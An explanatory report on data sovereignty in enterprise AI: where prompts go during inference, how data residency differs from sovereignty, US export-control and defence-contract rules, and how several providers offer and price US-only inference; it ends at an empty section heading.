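# Data sovereignty in enterprise AI: US-only inference and the use of China-based model developers

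## Where a prompt goes, and who has power over it

Data sovereignty is the question of whose laws and orders govern data, wherever the data is. It matters to companies that use artificial intelligence because many of them send text over the internet to models running on another firm's machines. This text, called a prompt, often includes material such as a contract, a patient's history, or several thousand lines of unreleased code. Running a trained model on a prompt to produce an output is called inference. Wherever inference happens, some firm operates the hardware and some government can give that firm orders.

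Companies have responded with two kinds of rule. One limits where inference can run, for instance by allowing it only in the United States. The other limits who can supply the model, for instance by excluding developers with headquarters in China. These are separate restrictions, since a Chinese model can run on a server in Virginia and an American model can run on one in Australia. The effect of either rule depends on which machines handle a prompt and who operates them.

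### The path of one request

An adjuster at a hypothetical American insurer opens the file on a car accident, which contains a police report, hospital bills and a doctor's letter, and asks the insurer's claims software for a summary. The software combines the instruction and the text of the file into one request and sends it to the provider's API (application programming interface), the address at which the provider's machines accept requests from other software. If the adjuster asks a follow-up question, the software often sends the whole file again, because a language model has no access to earlier requests unless the software around it supplies their text.

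The request travels under TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web pages, until it reaches the provider's front end, where the file is decrypted. These servers receive traffic, check the customer's account and pass the work inward. Another company may be involved at this stage. For its US and European addresses, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the network firm Cloudflare so that decryption takes place inside the chosen region. The first outside machine to hold the insurer's file in plain text may therefore not belong to the model's developer. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of its own AI servers, warns that a front-end machine of this sort can accidentally log thousands of requests while staff are investigating a fault.

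Before the model runs, ordinary processors extract the text of any PDF the adjuster attached, and other software picks a data centre with free capacity. The model runs on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations in parallel, which the developer may rent. According to Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?*, the company, which develops the Claude models, uses several cloud companies to process customer data.

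While processing the file, the model computes sets of numbers for each fragment of text and uses them to produce each word of the answer. Providers often keep these numbers in a temporary cache to avoid recomputing them when a user sends the same file again with a follow-up question. OpenAI may store them encrypted on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours. Anthropic holds them in memory and deletes them soon after a set period, according to its *API and data retention*.

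The summary then goes back to the adjuster, but the provider may keep copies of the prompt and response. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include both, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. Some customers obtain zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after answering.

Apart from safety logs, OpenAI may store conversations, depending on how the insurer's programmers wrote the software. One entry point to OpenAI's API, Responses, stores data for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Another, Conversations, keeps saved conversations until someone deletes them. Two insurers with the same model and the same standard contract can therefore leave quite different amounts of customer data on OpenAI's systems.

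The request may also go beyond the provider. Many models can call outside tools, such as a web search, a document store, or a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. If a model checks a hospital's charges against an outside price database, the database's operator receives whatever part of the claim is in the query and holds it under its own retention policy. The same applies to Slack and Google Drive, which process data on their own infrastructure, possibly outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*.

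### Why the provider needs readable text

The insurer could encrypt the file and keep the key if the provider only had to store the file or carry it as a message, but a model has to compute on the words. Apple says end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the final recipient can read the content, is unavailable for large models in the cloud because the hardware "requires unencrypted access to the user's request".

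The Government of Canada described the same limit for cloud software in general in a 2018 white paper. It planned to keep exclusive control of the encryption keys for its protected data, but conceded that a cloud application could process the data only after decryption, which would temporarily leave an unencrypted snapshot on the provider's machines.

Homomorphic encryption would avoid this, because it allows calculation on data that stays encrypted. The security firm Trail of Bits noted steady progress in *PCC* (2024) but still considered the method too slow for complex functions such as machine-learning models at cloud scale. Apple instead reduced the number of machines that can read a request. The user's phone encrypts the request for particular servers whose certificates it has checked, so the load balancers along the way cannot read it, but the server that runs the model still decrypts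 it. With an ordinary commercial API, the insurer should assume that the operator of the machines is technically able to read the claim file while the model processes it, even if the contract forbids it.

### Residency and sovereignty

Three terms describe where data is and who controls it, and sales material does not always keep them apart.

Data residency is a commitment to keep stored data, also called data at rest, in a named country or region. This data includes saved conversations, uploaded files and backups.

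Inference residency is a commitment that a model will process a request in a named country or region. For US-only inference, that country is the United States. Providers define the scope of this commitment differently. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* describes it as control over where Claude processes requests and generates responses. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* defines it more narrowly and exactly. It covers work on GPUs, while routing, text extraction and other work on ordinary processors may still happen elsewhere.

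Data sovereignty, as defined above, concerns legal power over data, which neither kind of location necessarily determines. TechTarget, a technology publisher, distinguishes residency, which concerns where the servers are, from sovereignty, which concerns whose laws apply and who holds the keys.

A clinic in Toronto can have data residency without inference residency or sovereignty. If it signs up for OpenAI's API and selects Canada as its region, it has data residency, because the customer content that OpenAI stores for it stays in Canada. It lacks inference residency, because OpenAI offers no regional processing there and may process the clinic's prompts in another country. Even if OpenAI processed those prompts in Toronto, it would still be an American company. The Government of Canada named as its main sovereignty risk the US government's power to compel an organisation under US law to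 hand over data it controls, wherever the data is, without notifying Canada.

A later Canadian paper set a very high bar for full legal control. According to *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts*, published by the Canadian privacy association FIPA, the government would have to deliver the service itself or use providers that operate completely under Canadian jurisdiction.

The term "data residency" can mislead buyers because it often covers every kind of location control. Anthropic's *Data residency* page, for example, describes two independent settings, one for where inference runs and another for where data is stored. A purchasing officer who ticks a box marked "data residency: US" still needs to know which of the two the supplier means.

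### Developers, hosts and gateways

So far, the developer has also been the firm that receives the request. This is usual with a hosted service, where a company reaches a model over the internet, through an app or an API, and someone else runs the machines.

Open-weight models allow another arrangement, because anyone can run them outside the developer's own app or API. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine its output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify. It counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models this way, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (whose models are named Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM).

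"We use DeepSeek" can therefore describe two different flows of data. If the insurer calls DeepSeek's own service, its claim files go to a company in Hangzhou. In its February 2026 privacy policy, DeepSeek says it directly collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China. European users' data does not go through a local subsidiary either. According to *DeepSeek and the China data question*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Chinese entity is the sole controller from the moment of collection. If the insurer instead uses a copy of DeepSeek's weights on a server in Ohio, the files go to whoever operates that server. The weights are a large file of numbers, and the operator controls where prompts go because it controls the software around them.

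That operator is the host, the firm that operates the machines a model runs on, whether or not it made the model. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is a host through its Bedrock service, which offers models from many developers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS places these models in accounts that the developers cannot access. The host can still keep data. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, customers can use a few models only if they let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and possibly have its own staff review them, though AWS does not pass them to the developer.

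Closed models, whose weights stay private, can also have more than one host, and the product names do little to show which company handles the data. A company can buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon is the data processor (the firm that handles the data on the customer's behalf), or through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic is the processor.

A gateway adds one more firm to the chain. It receives a request and passes it to one of several hosts, which gives customers a single bill and a fallback when one host is down. Unless the customer fixes the host, two claim files sent a minute apart may go to different companies. The web-infrastructure company Vercel sells a gateway, and its *AI Gateway Regional Inference* describes how a customer can choose the region for a whole team or for one request.

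### Four questions and the insurer's four routes

The word "sovereignty" tends to cover all of these issues at once. *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that the Canadian government's definition combines questions that are better addressed separately: who can access data, who can administer systems, what legal demands a provider may face, whether service can continue, and who captures the economic value. Security practitioners make similar distinctions. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, the researcher Assaf Morag advises companies to look beyond a model's country of origin and find out where inference occurs, what data leaves their environment, and who operates the infrastructure.

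For a company choosing a model, four questions cover the ground:

1. Who made the model?
2. Who runs it?
3. Where do the machines stand?
4. Whom can a government order to disclose the data?

The insurer has four routes. First, it can call a China-based developer's own API, such as DeepSeek's. Under the *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), the Hangzhou company owns and operates the platform, and mainland Chinese law governs the contract. Second, the insurer can run a Chinese open-weight model on an American host. Third, it can use an American developer's API with worldwide routing. This is the default at Anthropic, which may send traffic to the United States, Europe, Asia or Australia but stores the data in the United States. Fourth, it can use that same API with the inference setting on "us", which Anthropic defines as confining inference to US-based infrastructure.

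| Route | Who made the model? | Who runs it? | Where do the machines stand? | Whom can a government order to disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. China-based developer's own API | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek, by Chinese authorities |
| 2. Chinese open-weight model on a US host | DeepSeek | The US host | United States, if the insurer selects a US region | The host, by US authorities |
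| 3. US developer's API, worldwide routing | Anthropic | Anthropic, with its cloud suppliers | United States, Europe, Asia or Australia | Anthropic and its cloud suppliers, by US authorities and possibly by those where the machines stand |
| 4. The same API, US-only inference | Anthropic | Anthropic, with its cloud suppliers | United States for inference | Anthropic and its cloud suppliers, by US authorities |

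The last column lists only the most direct power over each supplier. A host or developer with operations abroad may also receive orders from governments there, even about data it keeps at home. The column also omits the insurer, which an American court can order to produce its claim files whichever route it takes.

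## Why companies restrict where their data is processed

The car insurer could choose worldwide routing over US-only inference without breaking any general federal rule on where data goes, but a manufacturer of military helicopter parts could not. Both might still write in their AI policies that models may process company data only in the United States. Whether this restriction achieves anything depends on why the company adopted it, and four motives are common.

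| Motive | Does it require a location? | What else can satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Sometimes: export controls and some government contracts do, most privacy law does not | Depends on the rule: a licence, a security authorisation, or encryption for stored data |
| Contract terms passed down by a customer | Only if the customer wrote a location into the contract | The customer's consent, or a provider the customer accepts |
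| Protection of trade secrets | No | Confidentiality terms, short retention, limits on which staff can read prompts |
| Fear of foreign intelligence | Not by itself | A provider beyond the reach of the government in question, or a model on the company's own machines |

### Technical data under export control

Suppose an engineer at an Ohio firm pastes the tolerances and heat-treatment steps for a military helicopter gearbox into a chatbot to check for errors. The engineer may have exported that information, depending on where the model runs and who can read the text.

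Two sets of US export rules apply to technical information. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the US Munitions List and related technical data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods, such as civilian gearboxes, as well as most other software and technology.

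The ITAR are much stricter than the EAR. Exporting ITAR data requires a licence or other approval from the State Department. Under the EAR, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item and the destination, and BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that an item can be subject to the rules without needing one. Published information is not subject to the EAR. The Ohio firm might therefore be able to send its civilian drawings to a server in Ireland without a licence, while the military ones would need approval first.

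An export can happen without anything leaving the United States. If a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, BIS treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. A release can be a conversation, an email, or a look at a screen that reveals the technology. The ITAR have the same feature. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019), the notice that introduced the ITAR's encryption exception, states that a transfer between US persons in the United States is never a controlled event, but that any release to a foreign person remains one.

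US-only inference does not prevent this. If the provider's on-call engineer in Seattle holds a work visa and opens a log containing the gearbox prompt, the Ohio firm may still have made an unlicensed export, even though the data never left the United States. Under the EAR's wording, a release requires the engineer to inspect something that reveals the technology, so being able to open the log is probably not enough. But the exporter cannot see which logs the provider's staff open, so it cannot tell whether a release has occurred.

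The same problem can arise without an outside provider. If a company lets staff query all its documents through a model, the model may show an export-controlled drawing to a foreign employee who isn't allowed to open the folder it is stored in. Choosing a different server region doesn't prevent this. The company has to limit each answer to files that the employee has permission to open.

### Whether encryption can replace location

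Both sets of rules contain a limited exception for encrypted data. Sending or storing technical data abroad is not an export if the data is unclassified and protected by end-to-end encryption of a specified strength. The ITAR version, in eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* (22 CFR 120.54), accepts encryption modules that comply with the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or other methods at least comparable to 128-bit AES, a common cipher. The EAR version (15 CFR 734.18) is similar. Neither version allows a company to deliberately store the data in a country on the relevant arms-embargo list, and both lists include China.

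The deciding factor is the definition of end-to-end encryption, which is nearly the same in both. The data must stay encrypted from the originator, or the originator's security boundary within its own country, until it reaches the intended recipient or the recipient's boundary. Nobody may give a third party the means of decryption.

Ordinary inference is hard to fit within this exception, because the provider has to decrypt the engineer's prompt. If the provider counts as a third party, the Ohio firm has given a third party the means of decryption and loses the exception.

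The firm could instead argue that the provider is the intended recipient. Under the ITAR, that recipient must be the originator, a US person in the United States, or someone with authorisation to receive the data. An American provider running the model in Virginia could qualify, but then the firm would not need the exception, because a transfer from one person in the United States to a US person there is not an export even if the data is unencrypted. A server in Dublin fails the test unless the firm has an approval that covers it. The Department of State's definition of an export also includes using keys or similar access information to put technical data into unencrypted form outside the United States, which is essentially what a Dublin inference server does to a prompt.

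The EAR text is looser because it does not specify who the recipient must be. An exporter might argue that sending an encrypted prompt to a foreign data centre is not an export until someone there reads it. That argument applies only to transmission. The firm is still exposed when the provider opens the text, because BIS also requires authorisation for any act that causes a release to another person, to the same extent as for an export to that person.

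When the State Department was drafting its exception, several commenters asked it to permit systems that decrypt data on the way to the recipient for software processing, such as anti-virus scanning or spell-checking. The department refused, requiring the data to remain continuously encrypted whenever it was outside an authorised security boundary. A language model that reads a whole engineering file is a far bigger intrusion than a spell-checker, so it seems very unlikely to qualify.

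Officials turned down two other requests that matter to buyers of AI services. The first was to extend the exception to tokenisation, which here means replacing words or drawings with random codes that only a key can reverse. They declined because no standard existed to set a minimum strength. A firm that replaces part names with codes before sending a prompt therefore cannot count on the exception, though the prompt may not be controlled at all if the remaining text reveals nothing technical. The second request was for a safe harbour for cloud customers who had obtained a contractual promise that their data would stay out of embargoed countries. The department said it would instead judge possible violations case by case. A provider's promise about location is therefore useful evidence of care, but it does not guarantee the exporter immunity.

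Storage and inference are therefore in different legal positions. The Ohio firm can keep an encrypted archive of its military drawings in most foreign countries as long as it alone holds the keys, but it needs approval to process the drawings with a model there. US-only inference is close to a legal requirement for anyone sending ITAR data to a commercial API, and the firm also needs assurance about the citizenship or residency of the people who can see the text. If it runs a model on its own machines in the US, it avoids the outside provider but still has to consider the citizenship or residency of its own employees.

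### Defence contracts

The gearbox maker probably also has contractual duties. The clause *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), known as DFARS 252.204-7012, requires defence contractors to protect certain unclassified information. Technical data with a military use is the typical example, so the same drawing is often subject to both export controls and this clause.

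A contractor that wants an outside cloud provider to "store, process, or transmit" such information must ensure that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services for government use. Inference is processing, so the clause covers an AI provider. According to *No Longer Cloudy* (2024), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Pentagon reads "equivalent" to mean that the provider must either hold a FedRAMP authorisation at the Moderate or High level or have an outside assessor confirm that it complies with the Moderate baseline. The provider must also accept the clause's terms on incident reporting and on access for forensic investigators. A contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after the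 report.

The clause sets a security standard and does not specify a country. A provider satisfies it by holding the right authorisation. Companies that rely on US-only inference to satisfy the clause are mistaken, because a provider without that authorisation does not comply even if all its servers are in Ohio.

An explicit location rule applies to a narrower group. The US Department of Defense's 2026 rules for buying cloud services, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*, require cloud providers to maintain government data within the 50 states, the District of Columbia or outlying US areas, unless the data is on the department's own premises or an authorising official permits another location. A matching clause binds contractors that use cloud computing to provide IT services to the department. The section's heading refers to storage and its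 text to maintaining data, so the rule most clearly covers data at rest. But it has no exception for temporary processing, so a contractor would be rash to assume that a prompt containing government data may go abroad, even for a few seconds.

These duties spread through the supply chain. A contractor must copy the safeguarding clause, changing only the names of the parties, into any subcontract whose work will involve covered defence information. A machine shop with twenty employees that has never dealt with the Pentagon may therefore find that its customer's contract restricts which AI services it can use. Customers can also add their own terms, and a prime contractor that cannot easily check every supplier's FedRAMP paperwork has a reason to add "US only". The shop then has a location duty that no regulator imposed and only the customer can waive.

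The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, was meant to check that contractors do what they have promised. Its final rule also covers cloud providers, which must meet the FedRAMP terms of the safeguarding clause if they process, store or transmit controlled unclassified information, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOD finalizes cybersecurity maturity model certification program requirements* (2024). A cloud gateway that only passes prompts along still transmits any such information in them, so it would appear to have to meet the same terms as the host behind it.

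On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the programme's second phase, which was due to begin on 10 November, and ordered a review. The Department of War's announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), keeps the existing self-assessments and states that the safeguarding clause still binds contractors. By late October the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). An earlier reorganisation of the defence procurement rules had also left the clause in force, according to *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, by the law firm Miles & Stockbridge. Contractors choosing an AI provider during the pause therefore face less outside checking but must still comply with the clause.

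### Federal agencies, police records and health data

Outside defence, the rules vary widely in whether they restrict where data is processed. FedRAMP is mostly a set of security controls. Its Moderate baseline has no blanket requirement that data stay in the United States, so the agency buying the service largely decides. The High baseline, for the most sensitive unclassified systems, restricts processing and storage to the United States or places under US jurisdiction. An agency therefore cannot tell where its prompts will go just because a supplier advertises "FedRAMP authorised".

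Criminal-justice information has a stricter rule. The export rules allow data to be stored abroad if it is encrypted. The FBI's security policy, which covers records such as fingerprints and criminal histories from its databases, allows cloud storage only in the United States, its territories, tribal lands and Canada, even for encrypted data. People with access to the unencrypted records also need fingerprint-based background checks. A police department that wants a model to summarise case files needs to confirm with its provider where the data will be stored and whether everyone with access to the unencrypted records has had these checks.

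HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of medical records, does not forbid hospitals from processing records abroad, although health data is the kind for which buyers most often mistakenly assume a location rule. The hospital must have a contract with the provider, called a business associate agreement, and must assess the risks to the data, which may include a foreign location. An insurer that sells only car insurance is not a health plan under HIPAA, even if its files contain hospital bills. Most other US privacy laws, federal and state, also set no general rule on where data is processed.

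The exceptions come from particular programmes and states. Medicare Advantage insurers and Medicare drug plans may use offshore subcontractors to handle beneficiaries' data, but they must report the arrangement to the federal agency that runs Medicare and attest to the safeguards. Some states' Medicaid contracts forbid sending members' data abroad. Florida requires many healthcare providers to keep electronic patient records in the United States, its territories or Canada. A Justice Department rule also restricts certain transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, a few other countries and specified recipients, but it does not require data to stay in the United States.

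A hospital group operating in several states might sensibly adopt US-only inference so that it can follow one rule instead of keeping track of all this. It should not tell its staff that HIPAA requires the restriction.

### Trade secrets and foreign governments

A company with no legal duty to restrict where its data is processed may still have a formula or source code that it wants to protect. American trade-secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Location is at most a small part of those measures, because it hardly affects who sees the information. A contract that bars the provider from training on prompts, a short retention period and a tight limit on staff access all affect that directly.

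Fear of foreign intelligence is different because it concerns a particular government. A location rule helps against a government that can seize machines or pressure local staff within its own borders. It helps much less if that government can give orders to the provider's headquarters.

Chinese companies share this worry. CUHK Business School's *When data security drives AI preference* summarises a study by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan University. They examined more than 28,000 exchanges between Chinese listed companies and their investors on online question-and-answer platforms from January 2022 to June 2025. Investors on these platforms often ask whether a firm uses or plans to use a particular AI model. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were discussed most, and adoption rose after each launched, but many firms held back from AI at first and moved quickly only once DeepSeek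 became available in early 2025.

The researchers attribute much of this hesitation to data. Firms that avoided foreign models and favoured domestic ones used data-related terms more often in their annual reports, which the researchers take as a sign that data is especially valuable to them. Some also had legal duties concerning data that leaves China. The study found that cost was not the obstacle. The firms still used foreign models for low-risk work such as translation and customer service. Investors seem to have approved of this caution. Share prices rose significantly when firms, particularly in strategic sectors, announced AI adoption, while announcements of foreign AI brought no gain or a fall.

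I would not read this as a clean measurement of motive, a cautious reader might object, and the objection has force.

OpenAI withdrew from China in 2024 and Anthropic never offered Claude there, so many firms had no dependable foreign service by the time DeepSeek arrived. Companies answering investors in public also have reason to give a patriotic or prudent explanation. The link with annual reports is stronger evidence, because lack of access would have affected data-heavy firms and other firms alike. It suggests that firms were reluctant at least partly because of the data they had at stake.

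### The case against location rules

A company that no law or customer obliges to restrict where its data is processed can reasonably argue that doing so raises its costs and reduces reliability but adds little security. An attacker with a stolen password can reach a server in Virginia as easily as one in Frankfurt, and a carelessly configured log can expose data in either place. A customer that confines its requests to one country also can't use spare capacity elsewhere when that country's machines are full or out of service. Even the export regulators accept that good encryption can protect stored technical data in most foreign countries.

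Defence contracting offers some indirect evidence on cost. The Department of War said it suspended the second phase of CMMC, a certification scheme, because "prohibitive compliance costs" were driving innovative companies out of the defence industry. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department then received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of which supported the pause. This evidence does not measure the cost of keeping inference in one country, since CMMC is a different kind of requirement and the respondents were contractors with an interest in cheaper compliance. It does show how heavily a uniform security rule can burden small firms.

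The main reply is that the encryption argument works for storage but not for inference, where the provider has to hold readable text. During inference, the machine's location affects which technicians have physical access to it and which police force can search it with a warrant. Location is also relatively easy to write into a contract, whereas a customer can seldom judge a provider's internal security. These advantages are real, but they are modest for a company whose main risk is a stolen password.

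A company can avoid much of the cost by applying the rule only to the data that needs it, as the Chinese firms did when they kept foreign models for translation and customer service. The Ohio firm could send gearbox drawings to an approved American service and let its marketing staff use whatever they like. To do that, it must know which files the rule covers. Contractors complained to the Pentagon that officials mark controlled unclassified information inconsistently, SC Media reported. A firm that cannot trust the markings has good reason to put everything, including marketing copy, under the strictest rule.

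## US-only inference: how providers offer it and what it costs

Many providers process requests wherever they have capacity unless the customer asks them not to, so a company that needs certain files to stay in the United States has to request US-only inference. This usually adds about 10% to the price. Providers differ less on price than on which customers can use the restriction, whether an individual programmer can bypass it, and what happens to a request when no US capacity is available.

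### Why requests travel by default

Worldwide routing saves money because providers pay for most of their GPUs around the clock. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao et al., 2025), a paper on software that spreads requests across data centres, lists an AWS machine with eight H100 chips at $37.56 an hour on a three-year reservation and $98.32 on demand. The provider pays for a reserved machine even when it is idle. If each region serves only its own users, each needs enough machines for its busiest hour, and many of them sit idle the rest of the day.

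Demand peaks at different times in different time zones. Xia and colleagues found in a public collection of chatbot conversations that the load in a single region varied over the day by a factor of 2.9 to 32.6, while the combined load of five regions varied by a factor of only 1.3. They calculated that buying enough machines for the combined peak, instead of for five separate peaks, would cut costs by 40.5%. In tests on real workloads, their routing system cut total serving costs by 25%.

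Sending requests abroad is practical because language models are slow. A model may take several seconds to answer, so the user will hardly notice the 200 milliseconds that a trip between distant regions can add. There is little point in sending web page requests overseas, because a server can often prepare a page in tens of milliseconds, less time than the trip can add.

A larger pool also absorbs sudden demand. Providers typically refuse requests with error 429, "too many requests", when they are short of capacity or a customer has exceeded a usage limit. *HACO* (2026), a paper on making language-model services more reliable, lists fewer 429 errors among the aims of cross-region routing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes this routing as a way to handle unplanned bursts of traffic.

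To keep a request in one country, the provider has to exclude foreign data centres before its software picks a machine. The software change is simple, but keeping the model loaded on enough machines in that country to cover the busy hours there is expensive. The customer also has to specify that the request must stay in the country. Anthropic uses a field in the request for this, OpenAI and Mistral use a separate web address, and Bedrock uses a prefix on the model's name.

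### Anthropic's request field and its Enterprise switch

In Anthropic's API, the `inference_geo` field sets where the model runs. It accepts "us" or "global" (the default). Each response includes the location where the model ran.

If the insurer relied on the field alone, programmers would have to remember to set it in every request. An administrator can instead set two rules for a workspace, a division of the company's account with its own API keys. The first is a default location for requests that name none, but any request can override it with one line of code. The second is a list of allowed locations, and Anthropic returns an error when a request asks for a location that is not on the list. An insurer that sets the default to "us" therefore also needs the allowed list, in every workspace that handles claims.

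The separate setting for stored data, called the workspace geo, also determines where Anthropic does some processing outside the model, such as converting images and running code. For now the United States is the only choice, and a customer can't change the setting after creating the workspace. This suits an American insurer, but a German company that wants its data stored in Germany can't get that from Anthropic's own API.

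The `inference_geo` field works with Claude 4.6 and later models. Older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, reject any request that contains it. A firm whose application uses one of these older models has to move to a newer one before it can use the field.

The Claude apps have their own setting for US-only inference, a single switch for the whole organisation. It covers every Claude app, including the programming tool Claude Code, and background work such as writing titles for conversations. Anthropic offers the switch only on Enterprise plans that charge by usage, not on Team plans or older Enterprise plans that charge per seat. Account owners and staff with permission to manage privacy settings can turn it on or off, unless the customer's contract requires US-only inference, in which case it is permanently on. The switch doesn't affect the API, so if the insurer's adjusters use the Claude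 app while its claims software calls the API, the insurer has to configure both.

### OpenAI's two kinds of residency

OpenAI's API customers get data residency through its sales team, which decides whether they are eligible. The customer chooses a region when creating a project and sends requests to that region's address, which for the United States is us.api.openai.com. OpenAI stores data in ten regions but offers in-region inference only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. Choosing one of the other seven, such as the Toronto clinic's Canadian region, determines only where data is stored.

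An eligible customer can also leave a project without a region and send individual requests to the US address. This suits a company with only a few sensitive files, but whoever writes the code decides which requests go there. For regions outside the United States, OpenAI also requires the customer to get approval for tighter controls on abuse-monitoring logs and sign a contract amendment.

ChatGPT has separate terms from the API. New Enterprise and Edu customers can choose data residency in any of the ten regions. Inference residency is available in the same three regions as the API, but only to "eligible" Enterprise and Edu customers who already have data residency in the region where they want inference. Customers who buy ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's marketplace can have it only in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), the company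 began offering European storage in February 2025 and added American and European inference for ChatGPT in January 2026.

An administrator can see the workspace's regions in the settings but cannot change them there. OpenAI says that when it changes the inference region, the new setting applies only to new conversations. An adjuster who keeps adding files to a conversation from last month may therefore still be using the old setting. The insurer should tell staff to start new conversations on the day the setting changes.

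### Amazon Bedrock's three options

AWS divides its cloud into Regions, each a group of data centres in one area, such as Northern Virginia or Ohio. AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes three ways to run a model on Bedrock:

- In-Region: AWS processes the request entirely in the Region that the customer names.
- Geographic: AWS picks a Region within a wider area, such as the United States or the European Union.
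- Global: AWS picks any supported commercial Region in the world.

In-Region is the strictest option, but it is often unavailable. AWS's *Claude Opus 5*, which covers a model released in July 2026, lists no In-Region option in any of the four ordinary US Regions on Bedrock's main entry point. A second entry point offers it in Northern Virginia, but with fewer ways to call the model. Most American customers will probably end up using the geographic option, under which a request from Virginia may be processed in Virginia, Ohio or Oregon.

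When software running in one of AWS's two Canadian Regions uses the US geographic option, AWS may process the request in Canada, even though the model name in the request begins with "us". A company that needs inference in the United States must therefore control where its requests start as well as which option it uses.

Programmers can also choose worldwide routing by accident. AWS offers newer Claude models through cross-region routing, and a request that gives only the plain model name fails, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*. The programmer must therefore pick a routing option, and AWS's sample code for Opus 5 uses the global one.

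An administrator can prevent this with an organisation-wide policy. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains that Bedrock checks a global request against a destination marked "unspecified", whatever Region AWS eventually uses. The policy therefore has to ban "unspecified" itself, or permit only named American Regions and block everything else. Banning Frankfurt, Tokyo and Sydney by name would not stop a global request from being routed there.

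According to AWS, global routing costs about 10% less than geographic routing. The difference dates from the 2025 release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, when, according to Anthropic, regional endpoints on Amazon's and Google's clouds began to cost 10% more. Anthropic's own API had no regional option at the time.

### Mistral and Fireworks

Mistral, a French developer, has global, European and American addresses. It does not commit to a location for processing requests sent to the global address. The European address uses data centres in the EU and in EFTA countries such as Norway and Switzerland, so it may not satisfy a contract that specifies the "European Union".

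Mistral's regional addresses offer less than its global one. They serve only the models that Mistral hosts in that region, and the only tool they support is function calling, in which the model outputs a request for the customer's own software to carry out. They do not support agents, batch jobs or file storage. Mistral's *Regional inference* states that the location guarantee does not apply to a workload that depends on an unsupported feature. A customer using the American address could therefore lose the guarantee it paid for by adding such a feature later.

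Fireworks is an American host of open-weight models, including Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. Customers on its Enterprise plan can restrict a whole account to one region. Fireworks says this setting rejects, rather than reroutes, any request that doesn't use both the region's own address and a model served there. If the insurer turned the setting on before updating its claims software, the software would stop working immediately. A customer with reserved machines outside the region would also keep paying for them while Fireworks blocked all requests to them.

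A Fireworks customer can set the same `inference_geo` field to "us" for a single request. If Fireworks has no copy of the model running in the US, the request returns an error.

### The controls compared

As of late November 2026, the five providers describe precisely what happens when a request breaks a rule, but they are much less clear about what happens when a request complies and US capacity is full. Where a provider promises US-only inference, a shortage should cause an error or a delay, since running the request abroad would break the promise. None of the five describes a foreign fallback for restricted requests.

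| Service | What it promises | Where the customer enforces it | If the region cannot serve the request | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Inference only on US infrastructure | Request, or workspace through the allowed list | Error for an older model or a location not on the list; no stated response to a shortage | 10% |
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | All inference on US servers | Whole organisation | No stated response | 10% on usage, none on seats |
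| OpenAI API | Storage and inference in the US | Project, or request through the US address | No stated response to a shortage | 10% on models released since 5 March 2026 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | GPU work in the US | Workspace | Unsupported features disabled; no stated response to a shortage | None for data residency; no published price for inference residency |
| AWS Bedrock, In-Region | Processing in one named Region | Request, backed by account policy | No routing elsewhere; the Region's own quotas apply | Standard price for that Region |
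| AWS Bedrock, geographic | Processing within the chosen area | Request, backed by account policy | Another Region in the same area | About 10% above global for some models |
| Mistral | Processing in the US or Europe | Request, through the regional address | Only models hosted there are available; no stated response to a shortage | 10% |
| Fireworks | Inference in the selected region | Whole account, or request | Rejection, or an error if no US copy exists | 50% on most models that offer it |

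All of these promises concern inference, and some related processing can still happen elsewhere.

### The insurer's monthly bill

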